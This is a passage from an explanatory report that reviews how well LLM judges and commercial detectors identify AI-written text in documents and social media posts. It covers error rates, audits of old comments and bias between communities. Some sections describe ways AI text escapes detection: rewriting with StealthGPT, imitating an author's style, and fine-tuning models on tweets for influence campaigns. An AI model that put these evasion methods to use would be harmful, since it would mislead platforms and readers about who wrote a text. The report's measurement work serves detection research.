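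Stronger models depend less on the prompt's wording, at least for some questions. Desai and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model from September 2026, about 5,500 documents under four increasingly detailed prompts. When they asked who wrote the prose, accuracy rose only from 88.3% with a bare question to 89.8% with the full prompt. When they asked who had the ideas, the model credited AI with human ideas 22.9% of the time with the bare question. Adding definitions cut this to 11.3%, and asking for structured reasons cut it to 3.4%. Apparently, Sol could identify AI prose reasonably well without definitions but needed them to judge whether the ideas came from AI.

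### Frontier models in late 2026

In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. Desai and colleagues argue that asking a chatbot would have been reasonable just a few months later. They tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, each with the same prompt and no web access.

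Their documents average 751 words and come from 24 public collections of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. Each document has two reference labels. The "ideas" label covers what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and their order, and the "prose" label covers the words. Each label can be human or AI, which gives four combinations. The bus post that a chatbot drafted from a person's idea would be human ideas in AI prose.

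The researchers count any human text that a language model has edited as AI prose, however light the edit. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Such a text would count as human under every minimum share of AI writing that Dycke and colleagues consider plausible, so some of the models' "errors" result from this strict definition. Because Pangram ignores very light edits, Desai and colleagues left such texts out of its score.

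Progress was fast. The table gives results on a sample of 860 documents, averaged so that each of the four cases counts equally.

| Model | Release | Prose label right | Ideas label right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight) | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

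The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.2, a closed model ten months older. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability across 61 models, which suggests that detection improved as a by-product of models getting better overall.

The averaging exaggerates the differences between top models. Only 50 documents have AI ideas in human prose, all of them short stories, yet they make up a quarter of every score. Claude Opus 5.5 got both labels right 81% of the time by this measure, ten points behind Fable 5.2. If every document counts equally, Opus 5.5 scores 84.5% and Fable 5.2 scores 88.9%, a gap of about four points.

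Ten models also labelled the full collection, though Fable 5.2 was too expensive to include. The three best, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 94% to 95% on prose. On the three cases that allow a comparison with Pangram, they scored 98% to 99% and Pangram scored 98%. On ideas they scored 89% to 90%, and IdeaLens, a detector trained for that purpose, scored 87%. Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs is one of the paper's authors, but the result does not favour his company's product.

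#### False positives

Desai and colleagues measured false positives on 9,687 English documents that they trusted to be human-written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-written, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one (0.01%), and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged 0.10%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, flagged 2.15%. Pangram's true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, so these results don't establish that it is lower than Gemini 4 Carbon's.

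They also ran a test on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, after all the models had come out. They had no independent record of who wrote them, so they used Pangram's labels as the reference.

| Detector | Flagged, of 9,687 trusted human documents | Flagged, of 812 recent articles Pangram called human |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | (reference) |
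| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% |

Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written texts that Pangram missed, and the test can't distinguish these from false accusations. The range of false-positive rates still matters a lot when AI text is rare. If 1% of 10,000 posts were AI-written and the judges did as well on posts as on these documents, Opus 5.5, which caught 93.0% of AI prose, would flag 93 AI posts. It would also flag about 10 human posts at a false-positive rate of 0.10%, or 337 at 3.4%, in which case only 22% of its flags would be right. DeepSeek caught 82.7% of AI prose, and only 28% of its flags would be right even at its lower false-positive rate of 2.15%.

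The 9,687 documents are also a cleaned set, left after the researchers removed 2,002 supposedly human documents, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected machine translation or other contamination. On all 11,689 human documents, Opus 5.5 was right 99.3% of the time, so it made about 80 mistakes. Only about 10 of those are in the cleaned set, so it must have flagged roughly 70 of the 2,002 excluded documents, or 3.5%. Some of these flags are probably correct, since a machine may well have translated the text. But I wouldn't assume the 0.10% error rate holds for posts in other languages or for messier parts of the web.

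### From documents to posts

None of the 24 collections consists of social media posts. The closest material is Reddit text in a collection called MELD, which also contains news, books, poetry, recipes and other writing. MELD supplies 659 of the 11,689 human documents, and if its eight kinds of text are equally common, only about 80 of these are Reddit posts or comments. The average document is also about forty times as long as the bus post.

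The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived applies to prompted models too. Some evidence suggests that the newest models also need longer texts. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written a set of human-written stories, it named the correct author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000. Naming an author is harder than spotting AI, so this result shows only the direction of the effect. Models may also tend to judge short texts as human, which is presumably why Baidya and colleagues added a line to their reasoning prompts saying that short answers can still be AI-generated.

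#### Texts the judge may have seen before

Most of the 24 collections were public before the newest models finished training, so a model may have learned some of the texts or their labels. Desai and colleagues tested for this with 200 stories that date from after Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were trained. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. That is good evidence against heavy memorization but weak evidence about false positives, because only 50 of the stories were written entirely by humans. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have about a 60% chance of flagging none of the 50.

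A judge could also recognize the writer. One of the 24 collections, from the research organization Epoch AI, contains passages written before 2022 by well-known bloggers, fiction authors and scientists with a lot of freely available work. Frontier models were probably trained on much of that work. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of recent comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in a community over the previous year, but only 2% for users who had been inactive there. A model that recognizes a well-known writer can easily answer "human" for that reason, which it can't do for an unknown person. It is unclear how often this happens, but false-positive rates measured on famous writers may be too low for everyone else.

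Dates are another possible shortcut. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that mention one and ran the models again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon changed at most four verdicts each on prose or ideas, no more than when they were run twice on the same text. DeepSeek changed 29 of its idea verdicts from human to AI. The three frontier models therefore don't seem to rely on the years themselves, though a post about a 2016 election can reveal its age without mentioning a year.

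#### Repeated runs and new versions

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. When run twice on the unchanged versions of those 190 documents, Opus 5.5 changed its prose verdict on four (2%) and DeepSeek on 15 (8%). At a rate of 2%, 20,000 labels would change in a collection of a million posts. If as many posts switch to AI as to human, the overall share labeled AI barely changes, but a researcher following individual accounts would see some of them switch from human to AI only because the model's answer varied.

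New versions are a bigger problem for a study that runs for months. Bhattacharjee and Liu blamed GPT-4's bad results partly on changes OpenAI had made to the model, citing other researchers who had seen its performance drop. They tested only one version themselves, so their own data can't show this. Desai and colleagues' results give better examples, because all their models labelled the same sample:

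- Claude Opus 4.7 got both labels right for 59.5% of the texts with human ideas in AI prose. Its successor six weeks later, Opus 4.8, managed 44.9%.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right about prose for 80.7% of documents in its September 2026 build and 74.2% in its October build. A different company hosted each build, which may have contributed.

DeepSeek's October build also wrongly flagged 14% of the human documents in the sample, far more than the 2.15% the researchers report for the full collection. The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, which suggests that the two figures come from different builds or settings under the same model name.

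A researcher who tracked AI-edited posts through spring 2026 and switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 when it came out would probably have seen a false drop in AI editing, because Opus 4.8 was worse at spotting AI prose overall. Between 2024 and 2026, however, models improved so much that a researcher who always used the latest one could find more AI text each year even if people's habits stayed the same.

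Downloading an open-weight model and keeping it fixed prevents the model from changing during a study, but the labels are less accurate, with more false positives in particular. With a closed model, a researcher can relabel the whole period using one version, or run the old and new versions on the same sample of posts and measure the difference.

#### Cost

Desai and colleagues report what they paid to label 1,000 documents. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a rough cost for a million:

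| Model | Per 1,000 documents | Per million documents | Prose label right on the 860-document sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.75 | $750 | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $12.52 | $12,520 | 92.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $92.76 | $92,760 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $195.31 | $195,310 | 92.4% |

The accuracy column counts every document equally, so it differs slightly from the averages above. Sol's price is for delayed bulk processing, and its standard price is about $27 per 1,000 documents. Pangram's standard price is 5 cents per 100 words, or about $376 per 1,000 documents of this length.

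Posts are shorter, and Pangram charges by the word, so a million 25-word posts would cost about $12,500, or $50,000 if it rounds each post up to 100 words. The cost of a prompted model would fall by much less, because the model still has to read the full instructions and write out its observations for every post.

Many studies don't need a million labels. To estimate what share of posts a judge flags, researchers can have it label a random sample of 10,000, which costs about $125 with Sol at the bulk price. If the judge flags 5% of them, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Labelling everything is only necessary when a study needs a verdict on each post or account, and individual mistakes matter most in those studies.

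## Controlled tests of detectors on short and informal text

Desai and colleagues tested models on long documents, but other researchers have run detectors on shorter, more informal text. These researchers generate the AI texts themselves, so they know where every text came from and can count both the AI texts a detector misses and the human texts it wrongly flags. A detector that catches every AI text in such a test may still miss AI posts from people who prompt differently than the researchers did.

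In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length.

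Matching human and AI texts by topic and length doesn't guarantee that they are the same kind of writing. In one published example, the human text is a short joke from a 2002 blog about words for people of short stature. GPT-4.1's counterpart is advice on respectful language, and Claude Sonnet 4's is a polite refusal to write the joke. Flagging that refusal as AI-written counts as a correct detection, although hardly anyone would post it as a blog entry.

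### Error rates by length

For each genre, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to maximize its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The table combines their results by length, weighting each genre by its number of passages and averaging over the four models.

| Text length | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed |
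|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 790 to 970 words) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| News and blogs (about 200 to 460 words) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Reviews (about 80 to 130 words) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Any genre, under 50 words | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Both detectors flag more human text and miss more AI text as passages get shorter. Originality.ai flagged about 2% of reviews. Jabarian and Imas left it out of the last comparison because it rejected some of the shortest passages. RoBERTa flagged about 38% of the human passages under 50 words.

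The last row is based on very few texts. The published rates correspond to 67 product reviews, 58 blog posts, 30 restaurant reviews and nine news passages. Pangram's 1.2% therefore represents about two human passages wrongly flagged as AI, and its true rate could be above 4%. Its worst result was missing 22% of short news texts by Claude Opus 4, which is two of nine.

The figures also make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so someone labelling unfamiliar posts would not know which to use. With a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human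 passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts.

If only 1% of posts were AI-written, about 45% of Pangram's flags would be right at the error rates in the last row.

### Setting the false-positive rate first

Detectors' scores are not on a common scale, so Jabarian and Imas propose first setting a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate a user will accept. The user raises each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate on known human texts is within the cap, then compares how much AI text each detector still catches. A school that might punish students would choose a low cap, while a site that only flags reviews for a closer look could choose a higher one.

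| Detector | AI texts missed at a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives while still catching nearly all the AI text. GPTZero gave about 14 human passages, or 0.7%, the same top score as the AI texts. To get its false positive rate below 0.7%, Jabarian and Imas had to set the threshold above the top score, so GPTZero flagged nothing.

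GPTZero objects that the study used the wrong score from its software. That score averages the results for individual sentences, and the company says users should classify documents with a separate document-level result. When the company ran its December 2025 version on the same texts and used that result, the detector flagged one of 1,992 human passages and caught 99.3% of the AI texts, compared with 98.9% for Pangram. This was a vendor's test of its own product on texts that had been public for months, and it apparently compared a newer GPTZero with Pangram's original results. The objection about the score is still fair, and it weakens the case that GPTZero cannot meet a strict cap on false positives.

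A cap also holds only for the mix of texts it was set on. At 0.5%, Pangram could flag ten of the 1,992 human passages. More than half of those 1,992 were novel excerpts, and 300 were reviews. If all ten flagged passages were reviews, the false positive rate for reviews would be 3.3%. Anyone applying a cap to posts needs to set it on a large enough sample of human posts from the same platform. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but one mistake in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, so their collection is too small to show whether a detector meets it.

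### AI text that imitates a writer

People can disguise AI text by changing how the model writes or by rewriting its output. Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial rewriting tool. Depending on the genre and model, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested whether detectors could recognize AI text that imitates a particular writer's style. The human texts were 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author, one from a plain request, such as for a short story about a lost dog, and one imitating the author's style. Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict without tuning any thresholds.

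| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plainly prompted AI missed | Style-imitating AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero (May 2026) | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Imitation was hardest to detect in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of passages, compared with 4% for blogs and 1% for fiction. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

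When the 99 authors are treated as the sample, zero errors in 495 passages rules out only false-positive rates above about 3%. Each author supplied five passages, and a detector that mistakes one writer's habits for AI may do so in all five. If the passages were independent, the limit would be about 0.6%.

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that this detector caught more AI text than its rivals but flagged more human text. But Jabarian and Imas, using fixed thresholds, found that it produced very few false positives and missed many AI texts. The tests used different texts, different versions of the detector and different ways of interpreting its output, so an error rate from one test doesn't reliably predict the error rate on another collection of texts.

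Leading detectors still easily identify AI text generated from plain prompts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, including Reddit posts, or on 200 counterparts written by recent models.

### Tweets from models adapted to the platform

Unlike these tests, *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) used real tweets. Its dataset has 11,000 tweets from before March 2022, with 1,000 on each of 11 contested topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. It also has 505,159 AI posts on the same topics, generated with two OpenAI models and two of Meta's open Llama models. The study was motivated by influence campaigns, in which someone floods a debate with posts to make an opinion look popular.

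In the simplest condition, a model wrote a casual tweet from a short description of a topic and stance. In another, Dawkins and colleagues first trained the models further on ordinary tweets so that their output resembled the platform's style. The table shows accuracy on sets that were half human and half AI, so guessing would score 50%. The adapted columns give a range because the researchers made two such versions of each model.

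| Model | GPTZero, plain | GPTZero, adapted | Classifier trained on the same kind of posts, plain | Same classifier, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 49% to 50% | 99.9% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.1% | 50% to 51% | 99.7% | 74% to 78% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 91.2% | 50% to 52% | 99.2% | 80% to 84% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 82.2% | 50% | 99.0% | 84% to 86% |

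An accuracy of 50% could mean that GPTZero flagged every post, flagged none or guessed, but its results on plain posts suggest that it flagged almost none. In a half-and-half test, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Since GPTZero was right 97.1% of the time on plain GPT-4o-mini posts, its specificity on human tweets must have been at least 94.2%, even if it caught every AI post. If it treated human tweets the same way in the test with adapted GPT-4o, where accuracy was 49.4%, its sensitivity there was at most 4.6%. A researcher using it to count AI posts from such a campaign would get a number far too low, and the detector's false-positive rate would not reveal the problem.

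Visible differences made the plain models' tweets recognizable as AI-written. GPT-4o's tweets were longer than human ones, with far more emojis, more hashtags, and fewer mentions and links. Additional training removed most of these differences.

Adapted posts were still partly detectable by a classifier trained on posts from the same adapted GPT-4o, which reached about 72% accuracy. On a balanced set, no detector's accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so TV must be at least 0.43 here. Classifiers trained only on plain AI posts scored between 50% and 56% on adapted ones. Training on posts from a sister model adapted with the same data helped, but less than training on the model's own posts. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy was 78% with the sister's posts and 86% with its own.

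Dawkins and colleagues also asked 250 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to judge whether tweets were written by a human or AI. Once unreliable answers were excluded, participants were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from plain GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the adapted version. So adapting the model had not introduced oddities that people notice but detection software doesn't pick up.

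These results apply most directly to English posts on X from someone who has prepared a model to write them. It is unknown how many people do this, and pasting in an ordinary chatbot reply is closer to the plain condition. In an intermediate case, where models reworded existing tweets or wrote variations on them, GPTZero's accuracy was between 62% and 85%.

### Other languages and platforms

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covers much more of social media, with 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Humans wrote about 58,000 of them, and seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing each human text three times in a row. This keeps the topics matched, but the AI texts are reworded human posts rather than posts a model wrote from scratch.

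Macko and colleagues found that off-the-shelf detectors did poorly. The best had an AUROC of 0.76, while Fast-DetectGPT had 0.74 and Binoculars 0.72. OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier scored 0.35, which is worse than guessing. When they trained seven models on the collection itself, every one reached at least 0.95.

Language mattered most for the ready-made tools. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.80 in English and 0.61 in Catalan, and a detector built for ChatGPT text scored 0.90 in English and 0.62 in Polish. Detectors did worse outside English on average, but some statistical tests did better in Hungarian and Czech than in English. Detectors trained on one language also transferred unevenly to others. Those trained on English Telegram posts averaged 0.96 on English, 0.94 on Croatian and 0.73 on Chinese. Splitting the same amount of training data between English, Spanish and Russian raised the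 Chinese average to 0.86.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a newer comparison, though not on social media posts. On one set of non-English AI texts, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% and an open detector caught 36.3%. Pangram 4 therefore missed about 29%, a much higher rate than Pangram reports for its main benchmarks.

Gab, a network with a lot of abusive content, was the hardest platform for detectors, and Discord was the easiest. Message length doesn't explain this, because Discord's messages were the shortest, with a median of nine words against 18 on Twitter and WhatsApp. The training platform also mattered. On Twitter posts, detectors trained on Discord averaged 0.82, those trained on Telegram 0.95 and those trained on Twitter 0.98.

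### What trained detectors learn from a test collection

A detector trained on the same kind of data it is tested on may score well because of how researchers built the collection. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 for classifiers trained on its own collection of single posts, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for ready-made detectors. The trained classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.72 on Fox8-23, an outside collection of tweets.

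*CrisisFake* compares 3,000 real posts about nine disasters with three variants of each: a lightly proofread version, an AI post written from the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI post. The researchers generated the AI posts with a Qwen model they had adapted to disaster messages. Across 14 combinations of method and model, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and prompted LLM judges had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. With thresholds tuned on other disasters for a low false-positive rate, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI posts.

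OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, did much better after the researchers retrained its last layer on other disaster posts, reaching an AUROC of 0.82. But a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links, punctuation and length, reached 0.78 on the original human posts and the factual AI ones. When the researchers evened out those features between the two groups, the retrained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. It had mostly learned small formatting differences that arose when the posts were made. It also gave different scores to the factual and emotional versions of AI posts, although the same model had written both.

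In 7% of the collection's sets, the proofread human post and the factual AI post are word for word the same, usually because the original was a short statement of fact. One is labeled human and the other AI, so every detector must get one wrong. It may be impossible to tell from the wording who wrote a post such as "82 killed in Philippines by earthquake".

### Which of these detectors people can still use

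Commercial detectors change faster than researchers publish tests of them. Jabarian and Imas used the May 2025 version of Pangram. Pangram then moved to the design described in *EditLens*, which all versions from 3.0 onwards share, according to Thai's *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (2026). Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2, which is no longer current either. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per* (2026), Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor, and the company planned to keep Pangram 3 available only until 30 September 2026.

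Pangram reports that Pangram 4 detects 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text as AI. The next version, Pangram 4.1, detected 96.7% of the fully AI-written documents that Desai and colleagues collected. The detection rates come from different texts, but the lower one is probably closer to what a buyer would get on unfamiliar material.

GPTZero has also changed since Dawkins and colleagues tested it. The company released model 3.7b, with what Napier (2025), in *GPTZero's Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025*, calls a complete overhaul of its training data, and the current model is GPTZero 5.0. The 2025 update targeted new models from the top providers, so it does not by itself show how well GPTZero now detects posts from a privately adapted model. The open tools, RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, remain as released, and anyone can rerun those tests.

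Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 3.3* that Pangram is meant for long-form writing in complete sentences, and warn that lists and templated text are more likely to cause false positives. Pangram now requires at least 50 words, so the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured on shorter texts apply to a use the company no longer offers. The median text on each of the five platforms that Macko and colleagues sampled had between nine and 18 words, so a 50-word minimum would leave more than half of the texts on each platform without a verdict.

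## Audits on posts written before language models existed

Practically nobody could post AI-written text before capable language models were public, so any earlier post that a detector flags is a false positive. An audit runs the detector on large numbers of these older posts from one platform to measure its false-positive rate there. The posts' dates make hand labelling unnecessary, whereas the controlled tests needed someone to collect human texts and generate AI ones.

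These audits can't measure sensitivity because the collection contains no AI text, so a detector that labeled every post "human" would get a perfect score.

The age of the posts can also distort the false positive rate in either direction. Statistical tests could wrongly flag old posts that were in their language model's training data, as Binoculars did with the US Constitution. A classifier trained on old human writing may do better on old posts than on new ones, because it has learned to treat the topics and slang of those years as signs of a human author.

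### Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019 and 2024

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues ran such an audit on American political discussion in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (2026). They collected 454,449 Reddit comments from r/Democrats, r/Republican and r/BlackPeopleTwitter, and 60,000 YouTube comments on news videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They compared comments from 2019 with comments from 2024, and kept only those longer than 50 tokens because early trials on tweets and other short texts produced even more false positives.

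Dutta and colleagues give 1 January 2019 as the date before which a post is almost certainly human, but the comments they scored are from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. This hardly matters, because GPT-2 text was far too rare on Reddit to explain the results. Spam accounts also matter little, because they argue that bots of that period mostly reposted or linked to things people had written, so the wording was still human.

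The audit covered four main detectors. Binoculars and RAIDAR work as described earlier. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model that learns to fool it, and Ghostbuster is a classifier that uses the probabilities weaker language models assign to each token. The table shows the percentage of Reddit comments each detector flagged, with 95% intervals. Every flag in a 2019 row is a false positive.

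| Detector | Year | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 2019 | 62.5 ± 3.9 | 40.0 ± 4.2 | 72.9 ± 3.8 |
| RADAR | 2024 | 72.2 ± 3.6 | 40.1 ± 4.2 | 70.1 ± 3.7 |
| RAIDAR | 2019 | 17.9 ± 3.4 | 11.2 ± 2.9 | 8.7 ± 2.4 |
| RAIDAR | 2024 | 23.3 ± 3.7 | 22.2 ± 3.6 | 10.2 ± 2.7 |
| Binoculars | 2019 | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 14.6 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 3.8 |
| Binoculars | 2024 | 15.1 ± 2.9 | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 20.5 ± 3.7 |
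| Ghostbuster | 2019 | 13.3 ± 2.9 | 18.1 ± 3.3 | 12.5 ± 2.8 |
| Ghostbuster | 2024 | 15.3 ± 3.0 | 17.9 ± 3.2 | 16.8 ± 3.1 |

Dutta and colleagues tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a 1% false-positive rate on the detectors' own test collections. On real Reddit comments, the rate was 9 to 18 times higher. If 5% of comments were AI-written, only 26% of those flagged by a detector with Binoculars' 15.2% false-positive rate would be AI-written, even if it caught every AI comment.

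The intervals are wide for such a large collection. Scoring all 17,747 comments from r/Democrats in 2019 would give a margin of about half a percentage point on a rate of 15%. A margin of three points corresponds to roughly 500 comments, so the rates probably come from only a sample.

### Why equal rates in both years make the flags uninformative

Binoculars flagged 15.2% of r/Democrats comments as AI-written in 2019, when there was essentially no AI text to find, and 15.1% in 2024. The 2024 figure is therefore what one would expect if nobody in the community used AI. Without the 2019 figure, it could be mistaken for evidence that AI writes about one comment in seven there.

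The audit would look much the same if AI had written some of the 2024 comments. If AI wrote 5% of them and Binoculars caught 90% of those, the flag rate would rise 3.7 points, from 15.2% to 18.9% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 15.2%). The margin of error on the difference between the two years is about 4.2 points, so the audit could easily miss that rise. If Binoculars caught only 30% of the AI comments, the flag rate would rise by less than one point.

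A detector's false-positive rate may change over time, so it is unsafe to treat the 2019 flag rate as a fixed background and count anything above it as AI. On r/Republican, Binoculars flagged 14.6% of comments in 2019 and 10.0% in 2024, a drop slightly larger than chance would explain. AI comments can lower a flag rate only if the detector flags AI text less often than human text. More likely, people's comments changed, and the false-positive rate changed with them. RAIDAR's flag rate on the same community rose from 11.2% to 22.2% over the same period. Some of that increase could be real AI text, but a researcher with only these two detectors could report either a fall or a steep rise.

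Dutta and colleagues describe a minor increase from 2019 to 2024 across all detectors, but their Binoculars figures fell in all three communities.

### Differences between parties and groups

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, and that they may disadvantage Black and LGBTQ+ communities. The table shows the differences between the 2019 rates in percentage points. The margins combine the published intervals, assuming the samples are independent.

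| Detector | r/Democrats minus r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter minus r/Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | +22.5 ± 5.7 | +10.5 ± 5.4 |
| RAIDAR | +6.7 ± 4.5 | −9.2 ± 4.2 |
| Binoculars | +0.6 ± 4.2 | +6.2 ± 4.9 |
| Ghostbuster | −4.8 ± 4.4 | −0.8 ± 4.0 |

On Reddit, RADAR and RAIDAR wrongly flagged Democrats' comments more often than Republicans', Ghostbuster did the reverse, and Binoculars treated the two parties about equally. The YouTube results are weaker. All three detectors in that comparison flagged comments on MSNBC videos more often than comments on Fox News videos, by two to four points, but only Ghostbuster's gap of 2.8 points was larger than its margin of error. Comments on videos from CNN, which Dutta and colleagues also class as liberal, were flagged about as often as those on Fox News videos, or less often. These figures support the claim that a given detector can be lopsided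 between political communities, but not that detectors are generally biased against liberals.

The detectors' results also differed for r/BlackPeopleTwitter. RADAR and Binoculars flagged its comments more often than those of the other two communities, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged them least often. The researchers don't know who wrote each comment, so the community is a rough stand-in for Black writers.

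The pattern is more consistent for LGBTQ+ topics. Ghostbuster flagged between 27% and 30% of 2019 YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, compared with 17% to 21% of comments on the same channels in general. The gap was at least eight points on each channel, well beyond the margins of error. RAIDAR and RADAR also flagged these comments at higher rates on every channel, though several of the gaps were within the margins. A platform that acted on such labels would remove or hide a larger share of comments about LGBTQ+ people than of comments in general, whether the commenters were friendly, hostile or neither.

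Researchers need to run this check before comparing groups. Otherwise, someone using RADAR could wrongly conclude that Democrats use AI far more than Republicans, when RADAR's labels already showed the same gap in posts from 2019.

### Retraining on wrongly flagged posts

An old collection can also help repair a detector. Dutta and colleagues used a method called anticontent sampling, which works much like Pangram's hard negative mining. They started with an equal mix of old human posts and AI paraphrases of them. In each round, they added only the half of the false positives that the detector was most confident about, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%.

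Retraining RAIDAR modestly lowered its false-positive rate on YouTube comments from 2019. The rate fell from 13.9% to 11.0% on CNN, from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC and from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News. Only the Fox News change is clearly larger than the margins of error. Because the rate fell most on Fox News, the gap between MSNBC and Fox News grew from 2.1 to 6.1 points, which the average improvement hides.

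Retraining on old posts can also create a false trend. After retraining, RAIDAR flagged 11.0% of CNN comments from 2019 and 16.7% of those from 2024. The rise could reflect the arrival of AI comments, or the detector could have learned to recognise old comments as human without learning how people write in 2024. Without retraining, the rise was smaller, from 13.9% to the same 16.7%. To avoid this problem, a researcher would need comments from 2024 that are known to be human, and a comment's date can't show that once language models are in use.

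Emi and Spero reported a much larger gain for Pangram, but they had far more documents to search and tested on text from the same sources.

### Do the results apply to current commercial detectors?

Dutta and colleagues tested research tools from 2023 and 2024, but not Pangram or GPTZero, so their conclusion that detectors in general are not ready for use is broader than their evidence. The audit still matters for research because Binoculars and similar tools are freely available and many studies have used them.

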